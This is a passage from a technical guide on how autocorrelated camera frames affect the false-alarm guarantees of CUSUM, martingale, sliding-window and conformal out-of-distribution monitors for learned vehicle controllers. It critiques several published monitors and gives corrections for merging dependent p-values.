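The last two rows can describe the same steering loop, logged once a second and 20 times a second. At the faster rate, 100 frames cover five seconds, and their average is hardly more precise than a single reading. The window correction is essential here. Without it, F would be 399, which is impossible because the variance of an average of 100 frames can't exceed 100 times σ²/100.

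Dependence inflates the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the nominal level is stricter. At r = 0.9, the 5% test raises about 13 times as many false alarms as it should, and the 0.27% test about 170 times as many. A longer window does not help. At the same r, the 5% test's false-alarm rate is 47% with 10 frames and 64% with 100, and it approaches 65% as the window grows, because the assumed standard deviation shrinks as fast as the true one.

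Widening the limits by a factor of √F restores the 5% false-alarm rate but makes the test less sensitive. For r = 0.9 and 100 frames, the limits move from 0.2σ to 0.81σ on either side of the mean. Narrowing them back to 0.2σ while keeping the 5% rate requires a window of about 1,890 frames.

The engineer should calculate F from the whole autocorrelation function, not just from the correlation between neighbouring frames. Suppose that half of a score's variance comes from an autoregressive signal with r = 0.9 and half from independent sensor noise. Neighbouring frames then have a correlation of only 0.45, which gives an F of 2.6 in the formula. The true F is 9.1, because the noise lowers that correlation without making the signal any less persistent. A 5% test corrected with the smaller value would still raise a false alarm 29% of the time. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of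 Correlation* (1997) uses the same model, an autoregressive process with additional random error, and finds that correlation can significantly change the run lengths of cumulative charts.

### CUSUM

Positive autocorrelation raises the false-alarm rate of a CUSUM chart, and negative autocorrelation lowers it. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, credit Goldsmith and Whitfield (1961) with discovering this effect.

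Johnson and Bagshaw (1974) proved that the running total of an autocorrelated process, suitably scaled, converges to Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, according to *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences* (Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018). Over long stretches, the total therefore behaves like a sum of independent steps with a different variance. For an autoregressive stream with variance σ², the variance of each step is σ²T.

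The simplest CUSUM adds up deviations from the normal mean, resets at zero and raises an alarm at a height h. Its ARL is roughly h² divided by the variance per step. With h = 20 and σ = 1, the ARL is about 400 observations for independent data, 133 for r = 0.5 and 1,200 for r = −0.5.

Most CUSUM rules drift downward in normal operation, and dependence inflates their false alarms far more. One example is the log-likelihood version from the first section, which is designed to detect a shift in the mean of normally distributed scores. Autocorrelation leaves its drift unchanged but multiplies the variance per step by T, so the ARL grows with the threshold b like exp(b/T) instead of exp(b). At the threshold of 13.8, which gives an ARL of a million for independent data, exp(b/T) is about 10,000 with r = 0.2 and 100 with r = 0.5. Actual run lengths are around six to eleven times these figures, so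 at r = 0.5 the detector with a guaranteed ARL of a million frames would raise its first false alarm after about a thousand frames, which is under a minute at 20 frames a second.

In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds (2008) computed run lengths for a binary stream, such as a flag that marks unusual frames. The flag is on 1% of the time, and its state depends on its state at the previous observation. They compared two CUSUM charts, one designed to detect a rise to 2.5% and the other a rise to 4%, with a chart that counts the flags in separate blocks of 100 observations and raises an alarm at five or more. The designs treat observations as independent. The table gives the mean number of observations to the first false alarm.

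| Correlation between neighbours | Block count | CUSUM for a rise to 2.5% | CUSUM for a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,135 | 29,249 | 29,051 |
| 0.05 | 16,957 | 18,465 | 15,784 |
| 0.1 | 11,200 | 12,661 | 9,972 |
| 0.2 | 6,000 | 6,988 | 5,108 |
| 0.3 | 3,763 | 4,427 | 3,168 |
| 0.5 | 1,925 | 2,271 | 1,663 |

A correlation of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero in a log of 1,000 frames, yet it shortens the run before a false alarm by 37% to 46%. At 0.5, false alarms are 13 to 17 times as frequent. The chart designed for the larger rise is affected most, because it needs fewer closely spaced flags to reach its threshold, and correlation makes flags occur in bursts.

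Later work found the same effect in other cumulative rules. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) derived an approximate formula for the cumulative score chart, a relative of CUSUM, and confirmed by simulation that its ARL falls as positive correlation rises. Harris and Ross (1991) also documented the deterioration, and were among those who proposed fitting a time-series model and charting its residuals.

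The alternative is to raise the threshold. For the log-likelihood CUSUM, b has to grow by a factor of T to keep the same exponent, and the detection delay grows with it. With r = 0.5, the threshold rises from 13.8 to 41, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 28 observations to 83. With r = 0.9, the threshold is 262 and the delay is 524 observations, or nearly nine minutes for a score logged once a second.

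The inflation comes from using the wrong likelihood, not from CUSUM itself. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) gives the likelihood ratio for an autoregressive stream with a known coefficient λ that stays the same when the mean shifts. The ratio depends on the data only through Xₙ − λXₙ₋₁, which is independent from one step to the next, so a CUSUM built on it has exactly the same run lengths as a CUSUM on independent data.

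A control loop that overcorrects produces negative correlation. In the steering loop, a gain of 1.5 sends the aircraft past the centreline by half its previous offset, which gives r = −0.5 and T = 1/3. The ARL then grows like exp(3b), so false alarms become rarer, but a threshold of 13.8 makes detection slower than necessary. A threshold of 4.6 would give the same exponent as 13.8 does for independent data, and it would detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about 9 observations instead of 28. The reduction in false alarms also applies only to tests for a change in the mean. If the positions are normally distributed, neighbouring squared positions have a correlation of r² = +0.25, so a CUSUM of squared positions, used to detect a change in spread, would raise too many false alarms on the same data.

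### A betting test

A test martingale's limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm fails badly on even a simple dependent stream.

For example, a flag might mark unusual camera frames. If it is off for one frame, it turns on for the next with probability 0.02. If it is on, it stays on with probability 0.62. In the long run it is on for 0.02/(0.02 + 0.38) = 5% of frames. This is Mousavi and Reynolds's model with a correlation of 0.6 between the flag's values in neighbouring frames.

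A bettor knows the 5% figure, assumes that frames are independent, and wants to detect a rise to 20%. The bettor therefore multiplies the capital by 0.2/0.05 = 4 after every on frame and by 0.8/0.95 = 0.842 after every off frame. If frames really were independent, the expected factor would be

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

so the bet would be fair, and Ville's inequality would limit the chance of ever reaching a capital of 100 to 1%. On the actual flag, the expected factor depends on the frame before:

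after an off frame: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.842 = 0.905

after an on frame: 0.62 × 4 + 0.38 × 0.842 = 2.8

The average of the two factors, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 1, so an engineer who checked only the average over a long log would find nothing wrong. But a martingale has to be fair given the past, and this bet is very favourable after an on frame. The capital shrinks slowly while the flag is off and grows rapidly while it stays on. In the long run, the typical capital falls by about 9% a frame, while the expected capital grows about 2.5-fold a frame because of rare, very large bursts.

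The chance of a false alarm follows from finding a power of the capital that does behave like a martingale. Raise each betting factor to a power θ and multiply it by the probability of the corresponding transition:

| | To off | To on |
|---|---|---|
| From off | 0.98 × 0.842^θ | 0.02 × 4^θ |
| From on | 0.38 × 0.842^θ | 0.62 × 4^θ |

Probabilists call this a tilted transition matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is the long-run growth rate, per frame, of the expected value of the capital raised to the power θ. At θ = 0 the eigenvalue is 1, because the rows are ordinary probabilities. It equals 1 at one other value, which solves

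1 − 0.62 × 4^θ − 0.98 × 0.842^θ + 0.6 × (4 × 0.842)^θ = 0.

The solution is θ = 0.199. The matching eigenvector gives the off state a weight of 1 and the on state a weight of 2.01. It follows that the quantity

Yₙ = (capital)^0.199 × (1 if the flag is off, 2.01 if it is on)

is a martingale on the actual flag. Start with a capital of 1 just after an off frame, so Y₀ = 1, and stop when the capital reaches 100. It can cross that level only on an on frame, which multiplies it by 4, so it lands somewhere between 100 and 400. At that moment Y is between 2.50 × 2.01 = 5.0 and 3.30 × 2.01 = 6.6. If the capital never gets there, it dwindles to nothing and takes Y with it. The expected value of Y has to stay at 1, so

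P(the capital ever reaches 100) lies between 1/6.6 and 1/5.0, or 15% and 20%.

That is at least 15 times the promised 1%. Starting just after an on frame doubles it, to between 30% and 40%.

The exponent of 0.199 plays the same role as 1/T in the CUSUM calculation. Ville's inequality makes the false-alarm probability fall like 1/c as the threshold c rises, but on this flag it falls like 1/c^0.199. Cutting the probability tenfold therefore requires a threshold about 100,000 times higher. To guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 1% from an off frame, the bettor would need a threshold of about 325 million, and detecting a real change would take correspondingly longer.

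A bettor that exploits the flag's persistence would do worse if it still set the odds as if frames were independent with a 5% rate. After an on frame, the factors are 0.62/0.05 = 12.4 for another on frame and 0.38/0.95 = 0.4 for an off frame. After an off frame, they are 0.4 and 1.03. These bets would be fair if frames were independent. On the actual flag, the capital grows by about 7.5% a frame in the long run, so it is certain to reach 100, typically within seconds at 20 frames a second. This correctly rejects independence, but as a shift alarm it has a PFA of 100%. Adaptive betting rules learn whatever pattern increases the capital, and in a closed loop that pattern may be ordinary autocorrelation. Setting the odds from the flag's own transition probabilities makes the bet fair again.

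### When dependence makes false alarms rarer

A limit on single frames behaves differently. Suppose a rule raises an alarm whenever a score lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, and the engineer has the right mean and standard deviation. Autocorrelation then affects only how the alarms are spread over time, not the chance α that any one frame raises an alarm.

Schmid (1995) proved in *On the run length of a Shewhart chart for correlated data* that if the scores are jointly normal, dependence never shortens the average wait for the first false alarm. For normal variables, the probability that the first k scores all stay inside symmetric limits is at least (1 − α)ᵏ, its value under independence. Summing over k gives an ARL of at least 1/α, about twice the bound for arbitrary dependence in the first section.

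Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated the size of the effect for autoregressive data. They found the limits that keep the ARL at 370:

| Size of r | Limit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 |
| 0.7 | 2.93 |
| 0.8 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 |

With a limit of 2.71, independent data would give an ARL of about 149, so a correlation of 0.9 makes the ARL about two and a half times as long. The sign of r doesn't matter because the limits are symmetric. Below about 0.5, the effect is too small to matter, in sharp contrast to CUSUM. Weiß (2017) notes that the multiplier depends only on the correlation when the data are normal, though in practice the engineer has to estimate that correlation along with the mean and standard deviation.

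Schmid and Schöne (1997), in *Some properties of the EWMA control chart in the presence of autocorrelation*, extended the result to a chart of a running average that gives recent observations more weight. When the chart's limits use the correct variance for the correlated data, long runs without a false alarm are again more likely than under independence. This proof requires every autocovariance to be zero or positive.

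These results seem to contradict decades of complaints that three-sigma limits raise too many false alarms on correlated data. Schmid attributes the disagreement to the choice of standard deviation. An autoregressive stream varies more than the random shocks that drive it, so limits based on the shocks are too narrow. With r = 0.9, the stream's standard deviation, σ, is 2.3 times that of the shocks, and 19% of normal readings would fall outside such limits. The limits are even narrower if σ is estimated from the differences between neighbouring frames, because those frames are similar. The estimate is then 0.32σ, and 34% of normal readings fall outside.

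Even with the right standard deviation, dependence clusters the frames outside the limits, so the wait for the first one is longer but the total number does not fall. The sticky flag shows this exactly if each frame where it is on counts as an alarm. If frames were independent, the first alarm would come after 20 frames on average. On the actual flag, it comes after an average of 50 frames if the last frame was off, and the flag then stays on for an average of 2.6 frames.

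Clusters can also last for days. Suppose that half of a score's variance comes from the day's weather, which stays fixed from morning to night, and the other half is independent noise. With limits at three standard deviations, a frame picked at random from the whole year still has a 0.27% chance of being outside them. But at 20 frames a second, a frame falls outside the limits about every 38 minutes on a day with average weather, and every four seconds on a day when the weather component is two of its own standard deviations from average. An operator would probably switch the monitor off on such a day. Ellens and colleagues similarly criticize the ARL for not restricting how much the number of false alarms varies. Their example is a hospital that monitors many patients at once, where a burst of false alarms could overwhelm the staff.

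Clustering also raises the false-alarm rate of rules that wait for several unusual frames in a row, such as the TaxiNet guard, which counts consecutive failures. The probability that the sticky flag is on for three consecutive frames is 0.05 × 0.62², or about 1 in 52, compared with about 1 in 8,000 if frames were independent.

### Overlapping windows

Even when the data are independent, test statistics can depend on one another because successive tests reuse the same observations.

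*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) assumes a correct time-series model, so the model's one-step prediction errors are independent. At each step, the method tests for a shift at each of the last K time points, using a statistic that combines all the errors since that point. These statistics are correlated because they share errors. If the errors were the raw data, the statistics for the last 100 and the last 90 of them would have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. Treating the K statistics as K separate chances of a false alarm would greatly overstate the risk, so Larsen and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. They aim for an average run length of 370.4 observations and use 21,512 simulated runs for each candidate threshold, enough to estimate the average to within about 5 observations.

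Many shift detectors are built without this step. They compare a sliding window of recent data with a fixed reference set after every new observation, but use a threshold meant for a single test. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) measured the effect using independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so only the overlap between windows could make the tests dependent. Their test statistic was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the window and the reference set. They set the level of each test at 1 in 1,000, which would give an ARL of 1,000 if successive tests were independent.

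With a reference set of 3,000, the first false alarm took on average 11 times as long as intended with a window of 100, and 72 times as long with a window of 500. Successive windows of 100 share 99 observations, so if one test passes, the next almost certainly will. Enlarging the reference set does not fix this. With a window of 300, the average time to the first false alarm levelled off at about 32 times the intended value.

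Cobb and Van Looveren treat this as a fault, because an engineer who can tolerate a false alarm every 1,000 observations gets a far lower rate, and with it more missed or late detections. "Conservative" here refers to the number of tests run, though, not the time elapsed. With a window of 100, the sliding test runs for about 11,000 frames before a false alarm. A test on separate windows, with the same level of 1 in 1,000, makes only one decision every 100 frames and would run for about 100,000 frames. Testing after every frame therefore produces about nine times as many false alarms per hour, even though each individual test is less likely to raise the first one.

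Overlap between windows also cannot compensate for autocorrelation in the data. With r = 0.9, 100 frames and limits at 3σ/√w, the first window has a 47% chance of a false alarm, before any overlap occurs. Autocorrelation changes the level of each test, while dependence between the test statistics affects how those levels add up over time. An engineer who tests the monitor on shuffled data will measure only the second effect and conclude that the monitor is too cautious.

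Automatic calibration has the same problem. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend simulating the detector on rearrangements of the reference data to set a threshold for each time step. This accounts for overlap properly, but rearranging the data destroys their autocorrelation, so the thresholds will be too low for a stream of camera frames.

If the scores are jointly normal, the two effects on a window average can be handled separately. The averages are also jointly normal, so Schmid's inequality applies whether or not the windows overlap, provided the limits use the correct standard deviation. With r = 0.9 and w = 100 frames, the limits are 3 × 4.15 = 12.4 times σ/√w, or 1.24σ. The ARL is then at least 370 tests, which is 37,000 frames if the monitor tests non-overlapping windows but only 370 frames if it tests after every frame.

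## Check what an existing frame-by-frame monitor guarantees

Several published monitors for learned vehicle controllers compute a conformal p-value for every camera frame or short window and come with a bound on false alarms. Conformal p-values need exchangeable data, and consecutive frames are not exchangeable. Before quoting such a bound, an engineer has to check how the monitor handles correlation between frames and whether the argument for that approach is sound.

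### Why normal frames fail a test of exchangeability

When a test of exchangeability rejects a stream of normal camera frames, the rejection is correct, because neighbouring frames are dependent. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, built test martingales to detect this kind of dependence. The easier of their two cases is the left-right stream from the first section, written as zeros and ones. Each value repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and the distribution never shifts.

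Their simplest bettor bets that each p-value will fall in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1 as the previous one. It multiplies its capital by 1.8 when it is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. On exchangeable data with equal numbers of zeros and ones, this bet would be close to fair. On the actual stream, the capital grows by about 45% per observation in the long run, so a hundredfold gain takes about 13 observations, or less than a second at 20 frames per second. In the harder case, where values repeat with probability 0.6, it takes about 230 observations.

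General-purpose martingales can be much less sensitive to this pattern. Vovk and colleagues also tried the Simple Jumper, which is not designed to detect repetition, and it performed poorly on the same data. That insensitivity would help a shift monitor, but a martingale that bets only on small p-values can still grow on normal frames, because correlation can keep the p-values small for a whole run.

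Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a martingale of this type. It multiplies the capital by εp^(ε − 1) for each p-value p and averages the result over all ε between 0 and 1. They write that the martingale will increase continuously on time-correlated frames even when the distribution has not shifted.

A normal run can raise a false alarm if its p-values stay low. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, which exceeds 1 when p is below 0.25. Over a long stream whose p-values are uniform overall, this bet loses about 18% a frame. But if light drizzle, well within the normal range, keeps every p-value in a short run at 0.1, the capital grows by a factor of 1.58 each frame and passes 100 after 11 frames. If every run had its own constant p-value, uniformly distributed across runs, a tenth of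 normal runs would reach 100 within 11 frames, and a quarter would eventually reach any threshold. Averaging over ε raises the last share from a quarter to 37%.

### The emergency-braking monitor

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and a second network applies the brakes. In normal operation, the simulator's rain setting is between 0 and 20 out of 100. Rain changes only the camera images, not the grip of the tyres. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images and kept another 2,040 for calibration.

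They offer two ways to deal with the correlation between frames. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a range of plausible codes and can rebuild an image from any code in that range. For each camera frame, the monitor draws N codes, rebuilds N images, and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. It combines the N p-values into a martingale value for that frame, then adds up the logarithms of these values over time with a CUSUM rule.

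The alternative uses a network that maps normal images close to a single point, so an image's distance from that point measures its strangeness. This network gives only one p-value per frame, and the monitor computes the martingale over a sliding window of the last N frames. The monitor raises an alarm when the logarithm of the martingale exceeds a threshold.

The test had 200 runs, 108 of them normal. With resampling, the monitor raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of the 108, depending on the settings, and detected heavy rain after about 18 to 20 frames on average. The sliding window gave these results:

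| Frames in window | Threshold (logarithm) | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Mean delay, frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 |

No setting missed a shifted run. But Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds with a simple search for a mean delay under 25 frames, and they don't describe a separate set of runs for that search. If they used the test runs, the false-alarm counts would understate the rate on new runs. Even with thresholds chosen on separate runs, zero false alarms in 108 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7% per run, at 95% confidence.

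The thresholds can also be used to check the theory. If the p-values in a window were independent and uniform, the martingale would have an expected value of 1, and by Markov's inequality it would exceed e¹⁶ (the threshold, if the logarithms are natural) in at most one window in 8.9 million. Cai and Koutsoukos describe one normal run of 140 frames. If the others are about as long, the 108 runs contain roughly 15,000 windows. With valid p-values, the chance of any window crossing the threshold would be less than 1 in 500, but one of the runs crossed it.

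Correlation is one possible cause. Another is the p-value formula, which computes the fraction of the 2,040 calibration images that are at least as strange as the new frame. A frame stranger than all of them gets a p-value of zero, which makes the martingale infinite. With independent normal frames, this would happen on average once in 2,041 frames. The later monitors described below add one to the numerator and denominator, so the p-value is never zero.

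### Why resampling and short windows do not restore the guarantee

The N rebuilt images are exchangeable with one another, but that does not imply that their p-values are independent and uniform, so the argument for resampling fails. A conformal p-value compares an image with the calibration images, so each rebuilt image must be exchangeable with those as well. All N copies come from one frame, and if that frame is unusual, all N p-values will tend to be small.

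In the extreme case, the ten copies hardly differ and give ten equal p-values, so the monitor counts one observation ten times. With ε = 0.5, the capital for that frame is (0.5/√p)¹⁰, which reaches 100 whenever p is below 0.0995. About 10% of normal frames would therefore bring the capital to 100, which would happen at most 1% of the time with valid p-values.

Two years later, the same researchers reversed the claim in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022). They write that the p-values of the copies are not independent and uniform, but remain useful because a shifted image still produces many small ones. The method is therefore a heuristic, and its false-alarm rate depends entirely on the chosen thresholds. They also report that, with resampling, the martingale values of normal and shifted frames overlap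 by about 32%, and that the CUSUM step brings false alarms close to zero. That step adds up values from neighbouring frames, which are correlated.

In one normal run, the car passes a speed-limit sign after about five seconds, and the autoencoder reconstructs the sign badly. The p-values drop while the sign is in view and recover once the car has passed it. The monitor treats each of these small p-values as new evidence, even though they all come from the same sign.

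The sliding window has the same weakness. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos justified it by assuming that the camera's frame rate is high relative to the car's motion, so that the frames in a short window differ only by random noise and are exchangeable. Such frames are exchangeable with one another, but they all show the same scene, while the calibration images show many. The better this assumption holds, the more the window resembles a single frame counted N times.

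The 2022 paper instead sets the window length from the autocorrelation of the scores. In the braking example, the average absolute autocorrelation falls below 0.1 beyond nine frames, so the window has ten. This does not make the ten neighbouring frames inside a window independent, though it would be a sensible reason to keep only every tenth frame, a remedy covered in a later section. An autocorrelation measured within one run also misses dependence caused by conditions that stay constant during the run, such as the weather.

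Shuffling the training data does not help either. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle the images before splitting them into training and calibration sets. This makes the two sets exchangeable with each other, but not with frames from a new drive, which were not part of the shuffle. In their test on real road images, all 3,556 training images and 889 calibration images come from a single drive in cloudy weather, so the calibration set has only one example of how a cloudy day can look.

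### CODiT treats a window as one observation

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of the problem by scoring a whole window of 16 frames at once. The monitor changes the window in a randomly chosen way, for example by reversing it, shuffling it or playing it at double speed. A network trained on normal windows then predicts which change the monitor made, and its error is the strangeness score. Correlation within the window does no harm because the window is a single observation. The score can also detect faults that no single frame reveals, such as a camera frozen on one image.

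The calibration set is also sound. Kaur and colleagues take exactly one window from each calibration run, so if the runs are independent, the calibration windows are too. But using only one window per run makes the p-value coarse. Their driving experiment has 13 calibration runs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 7%. A single p-value would need at least 99 runs to support a 1% false-alarm rate.

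To get smaller values, CODiT repeats the procedure 20 times, each time with a random change and a random choice of calibration windows. It combines the resulting p-values by Fisher's method, which multiplies them and compares the product with its distribution for independent p-values. Kaur and colleagues argue that the 20 p-values are independent because the monitor draws the changes and calibration windows independently.

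That argument has the same gap as the one for resampled frames. All 20 p-values describe the same window, so they are independent only when that window is held fixed. If a normal window is a little unusual, it will probably be unusual under most of the changes. In the extreme case where all 20 p-values are equal, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% raises an alarm whenever that value is below 0.248, which happens for about a quarter of normal windows.

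The experimental results look better than this worst case. Using five p-values per window on real driving videos, Kaur and colleagues found that the average false-alarm rate matched the nominal rate at every level from 5% to 50%. The random changes may cause enough of the variation in the scores to keep the dependence mild. But for this test they calibrated on about 862 overlapping windows from 34 runs, while their proof requires one window per run. They also tested no level below 5% per window, which is far too high for continuous driving.

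Reusing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent, even when the new observations are independent. If the set happens to contain too few unusual examples, all later p-values will tend to be too small. Vovk's result on independent p-values, described in the first section, does not cover this case because it assumes that each new observation joins the comparison set.

For a monitor with 1,000 independent calibration scores and a 1% threshold, the true false-alarm rate given those scores follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution. The rate averages 1%, and for 95% of calibration sets it falls between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The correlation between any two alarms is about 0.001, but unlike autocorrelation, it doesn't shrink as the frames get further apart. A monitor with an unlucky calibration set therefore keeps its higher false-alarm rate until someone recalibrates it.

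Kaur and colleagues' bound holds on average over calibration sets. They write that extending it to a sequence of inputs would require an independent calibration set for every input. Because that is impractical in real time, they reuse the same sets and warn that the average rate over a sequence may exceed the nominal rate.

### Merging p-values that depend on one another

Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, keep one p-value per frame and address the correlation when they merge the p-values. Their monitor stores a small set of typical training images, 141 in the main experiment, and scores a frame by its distance from the most similar one. It then takes the harmonic mean of the p-values in a sliding window of n frames:

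H = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ).

The monitor raises an alarm when H falls below a critical value. With six frames per window and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% per window, it raised no false alarms in 26 normal braking runs and detected all 74 runs with heavy rain. The resampling monitor from 2020 raised false alarms in two of the same 26 runs. In a separate check over ten random splits of the data, the average false-alarm rate per window did not exceed the nominal rate for nominal rates from 1% to 20%.

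The harmonic mean has an advantage for camera frames. If all six p-values are equal, H equals them too, so counting one scene six times does not create extra evidence. The martingale and Fisher's method both fail in that case. The difficulty with the harmonic mean arises when the p-values are only partly dependent.

Yang and colleagues give a theorem which states that H falls below any level ε with probability at most ε. This is false even for independent p-values. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, proved that the probability is then strictly greater than ε at every level. For two independent p-values it is

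ε + (ε²/2) × log(2/ε − 1),

or 5.5% at a nominal 5%. The monitor itself does not use ε as its threshold. It uses a slightly stricter critical value that the geneticist Daniel Wilson derived, so its guarantee depends on whether that value allows for correlation.

Wilson's original paper, *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, lists robustness to positive dependence among the method's properties. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols objected in a published letter, describing a model with mild dependence in which a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 9%. Wilson replied in *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests* (2019), rejecting their claim that the paper was in error but accepting that the limitation is important and that critics could fairly say the paper had not qualified its statement enough. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (Wilson,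 2020) states more explicitly that the thresholds formally assume independence and have "a degree of robustness" to dependence.

The reply also gives a condition under which the method is robust. As x approaches zero, the chance that one p-value is below x, given that another is, must also approach zero. Even then, the false-alarm rate approaches the nominal rate only as the nominal rate approaches zero, so it may still be too high at a nominal 5%. Camera frames may not meet this condition. If one frame is among the strangest in a thousand because a sign fills the view, the next frame probably is too, and a more extreme cut-off probably wouldn't change that.

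Some forms of dependence are worse than any in the letter. Suppose that whenever one of two p-values is below 0.1, the other is 0.1 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Each is still uniform. But when they are below 0.1, their harmonic mean is never above 0.05 (for 0.02 and 0.08, it is 0.032), so a 5% test on the harmonic mean would raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Neighbouring frames are unlikely to behave like this, but a guarantee for arbitrary dependence has to cover it.

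Chen and colleagues report a result of Vovk and Wang that the harmonic mean of n p-values is valid under any dependence after a correction that grows like log n. For six p-values the correction is a factor of about 3.84. If each frame's p-value is valid, the false-alarm rate per window in Yang and colleagues' method therefore can't exceed about 3.8% at the nominal 1%. An engineer who wants a defensible figure can quote 3.8% or tighten the threshold.

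The arithmetic mean has a simpler correction, with a short proof. To test at level α, give each p-value the score

g(p) = (2/α)(1 − p/α) if p is below α, and 0 otherwise.

A uniform p-value has an expected score of 1. The score function g is convex, so if the p-values average α/2 or less, their scores average at least g(α/2) = 1/α. The average score has expectation 1 however the p-values depend on one another, so by Markov's inequality the average score is at least 1/α with probability at most α. Twice the arithmetic mean is therefore a valid p-value under any dependence. Similar arguments prove the other corrections.

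The next table compares these rules for a window of six frames at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column shows how small the p-values must be to raise an alarm if a shift makes all six equal. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six. Simes's method multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by 6/i, for each i, and takes the smallest result.

| Rule | Dependence it allows | Required p-value in all six frames |
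|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | None | 0.11 |
| Simes | None, or certain forms | 0.010 |
| Harmonic mean with Wilson's threshold | None formally; approximate under some forms at low levels | Just under 0.010 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | Any | 0.0050 |
| e × geometric mean | Any | 0.0037 |
| 3.84 × harmonic mean | Any | 0.0026 |
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.0017 |

Fisher's method looks far more sensitive only because it counts the same evidence six times. Among the rules that allow any dependence, twice the arithmetic mean does best when a shift affects every frame. But a single ordinary frame with a p-value of 0.5 brings the average above 0.08 and prevents an alarm. Bonferroni's method needs only one very strange frame to raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues recommend Simes's method or the Cauchy combination as alternatives to the harmonic mean, because both are valid under several forms of dependence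 and perform about as well.

Invalid p-values are the more serious problem for Yang and colleagues' monitor, because no merging rule can repair them. The monitor's 1,000 calibration frames are drawn at random from about 20 runs, or about 50 per run. Suppose each run has its own level of strangeness, set by the light or the rain, and frames within a run hardly vary. A new normal run then has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being stranger than all 20 calibration runs. If it is, all its frames get the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, and every merging rule in the table raises an alarm. Adding more frames from the same 20 runs would not lower this chance. Zero false alarms in 26 runs is compatible with a 4.8% false-alarm rate, which would produce that result about 28% of the time.

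### A bound per window does not cover a drive

A driver cares about the probability of a false alarm during an episode. This is the familywise error rate (*Multiple testing*, 2026), with each window as one hypothesis. A 1% bound on each window's false-alarm probability puts almost no limit on this rate.

The braking runs last about 120 frames, which gives 115 sliding windows of six frames. A 1% false-alarm rate per window would cause a false alarm in 69% of normal runs if the windows were independent, and in 1% if all the windows in a run always agreed. Other kinds of dependence can push the rate above 69%. For example, the final frame of every run might be the most unusual because the stopped car fills the picture. A monitor that flags only that frame flags fewer than 1% of all frames but raises a false alarm in every run.

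The simplest way to bound the false-alarm rate over a whole run is to divide the permitted rate by the number of windows. To limit false alarms to 1% of runs, each of the 115 windows would need a significance level of 0.0087%. A conformal p-value cannot be that small without about 11,500 calibration scores. An hour of driving has 72,000 windows and would need 7.2 million scores. The 20 calibration runs showed that the bound holds only if the scores come from separate runs.

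*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT from windows to whole runs by merging the p-values of all the sliding windows in a run. It compares merging by the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means and by Bonferroni's method. Because sliding windows share frames, the guarantee holds only if each window's p-value is valid and the merging uses the corrections for arbitrary dependence.

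A merged p-value covers one decision per run, so a monitor that recomputes it after every window and compares it with the same threshold is again testing repeatedly. To allow an alarm before the run ends, the engineer can fix the number of windows in advance and count each window that has not yet happened as a p-value of 1. The merged value then cannot rise as the run continues, so the test would also reject at the end of any run that raises an early alarm.

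This early alarm can still be slow. The harmonic mean needs a correction factor of about 7.6 for 115 windows. If each window's p-value comes from 1,000 independent calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the monitor needs 88 windows with that p-value before it can raise an alarm at the 1% level. That takes 4.4 seconds at 20 frames a second. By then, a car that started braking at 95 kilometres an hour has covered most of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

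## Use whole episodes as the unit of testing

Adding more frames from the same 20 braking episodes did not lower the false-alarm rate, because each episode was effectively one observation. An engineer can account for this by reducing each episode to one number and testing those numbers.

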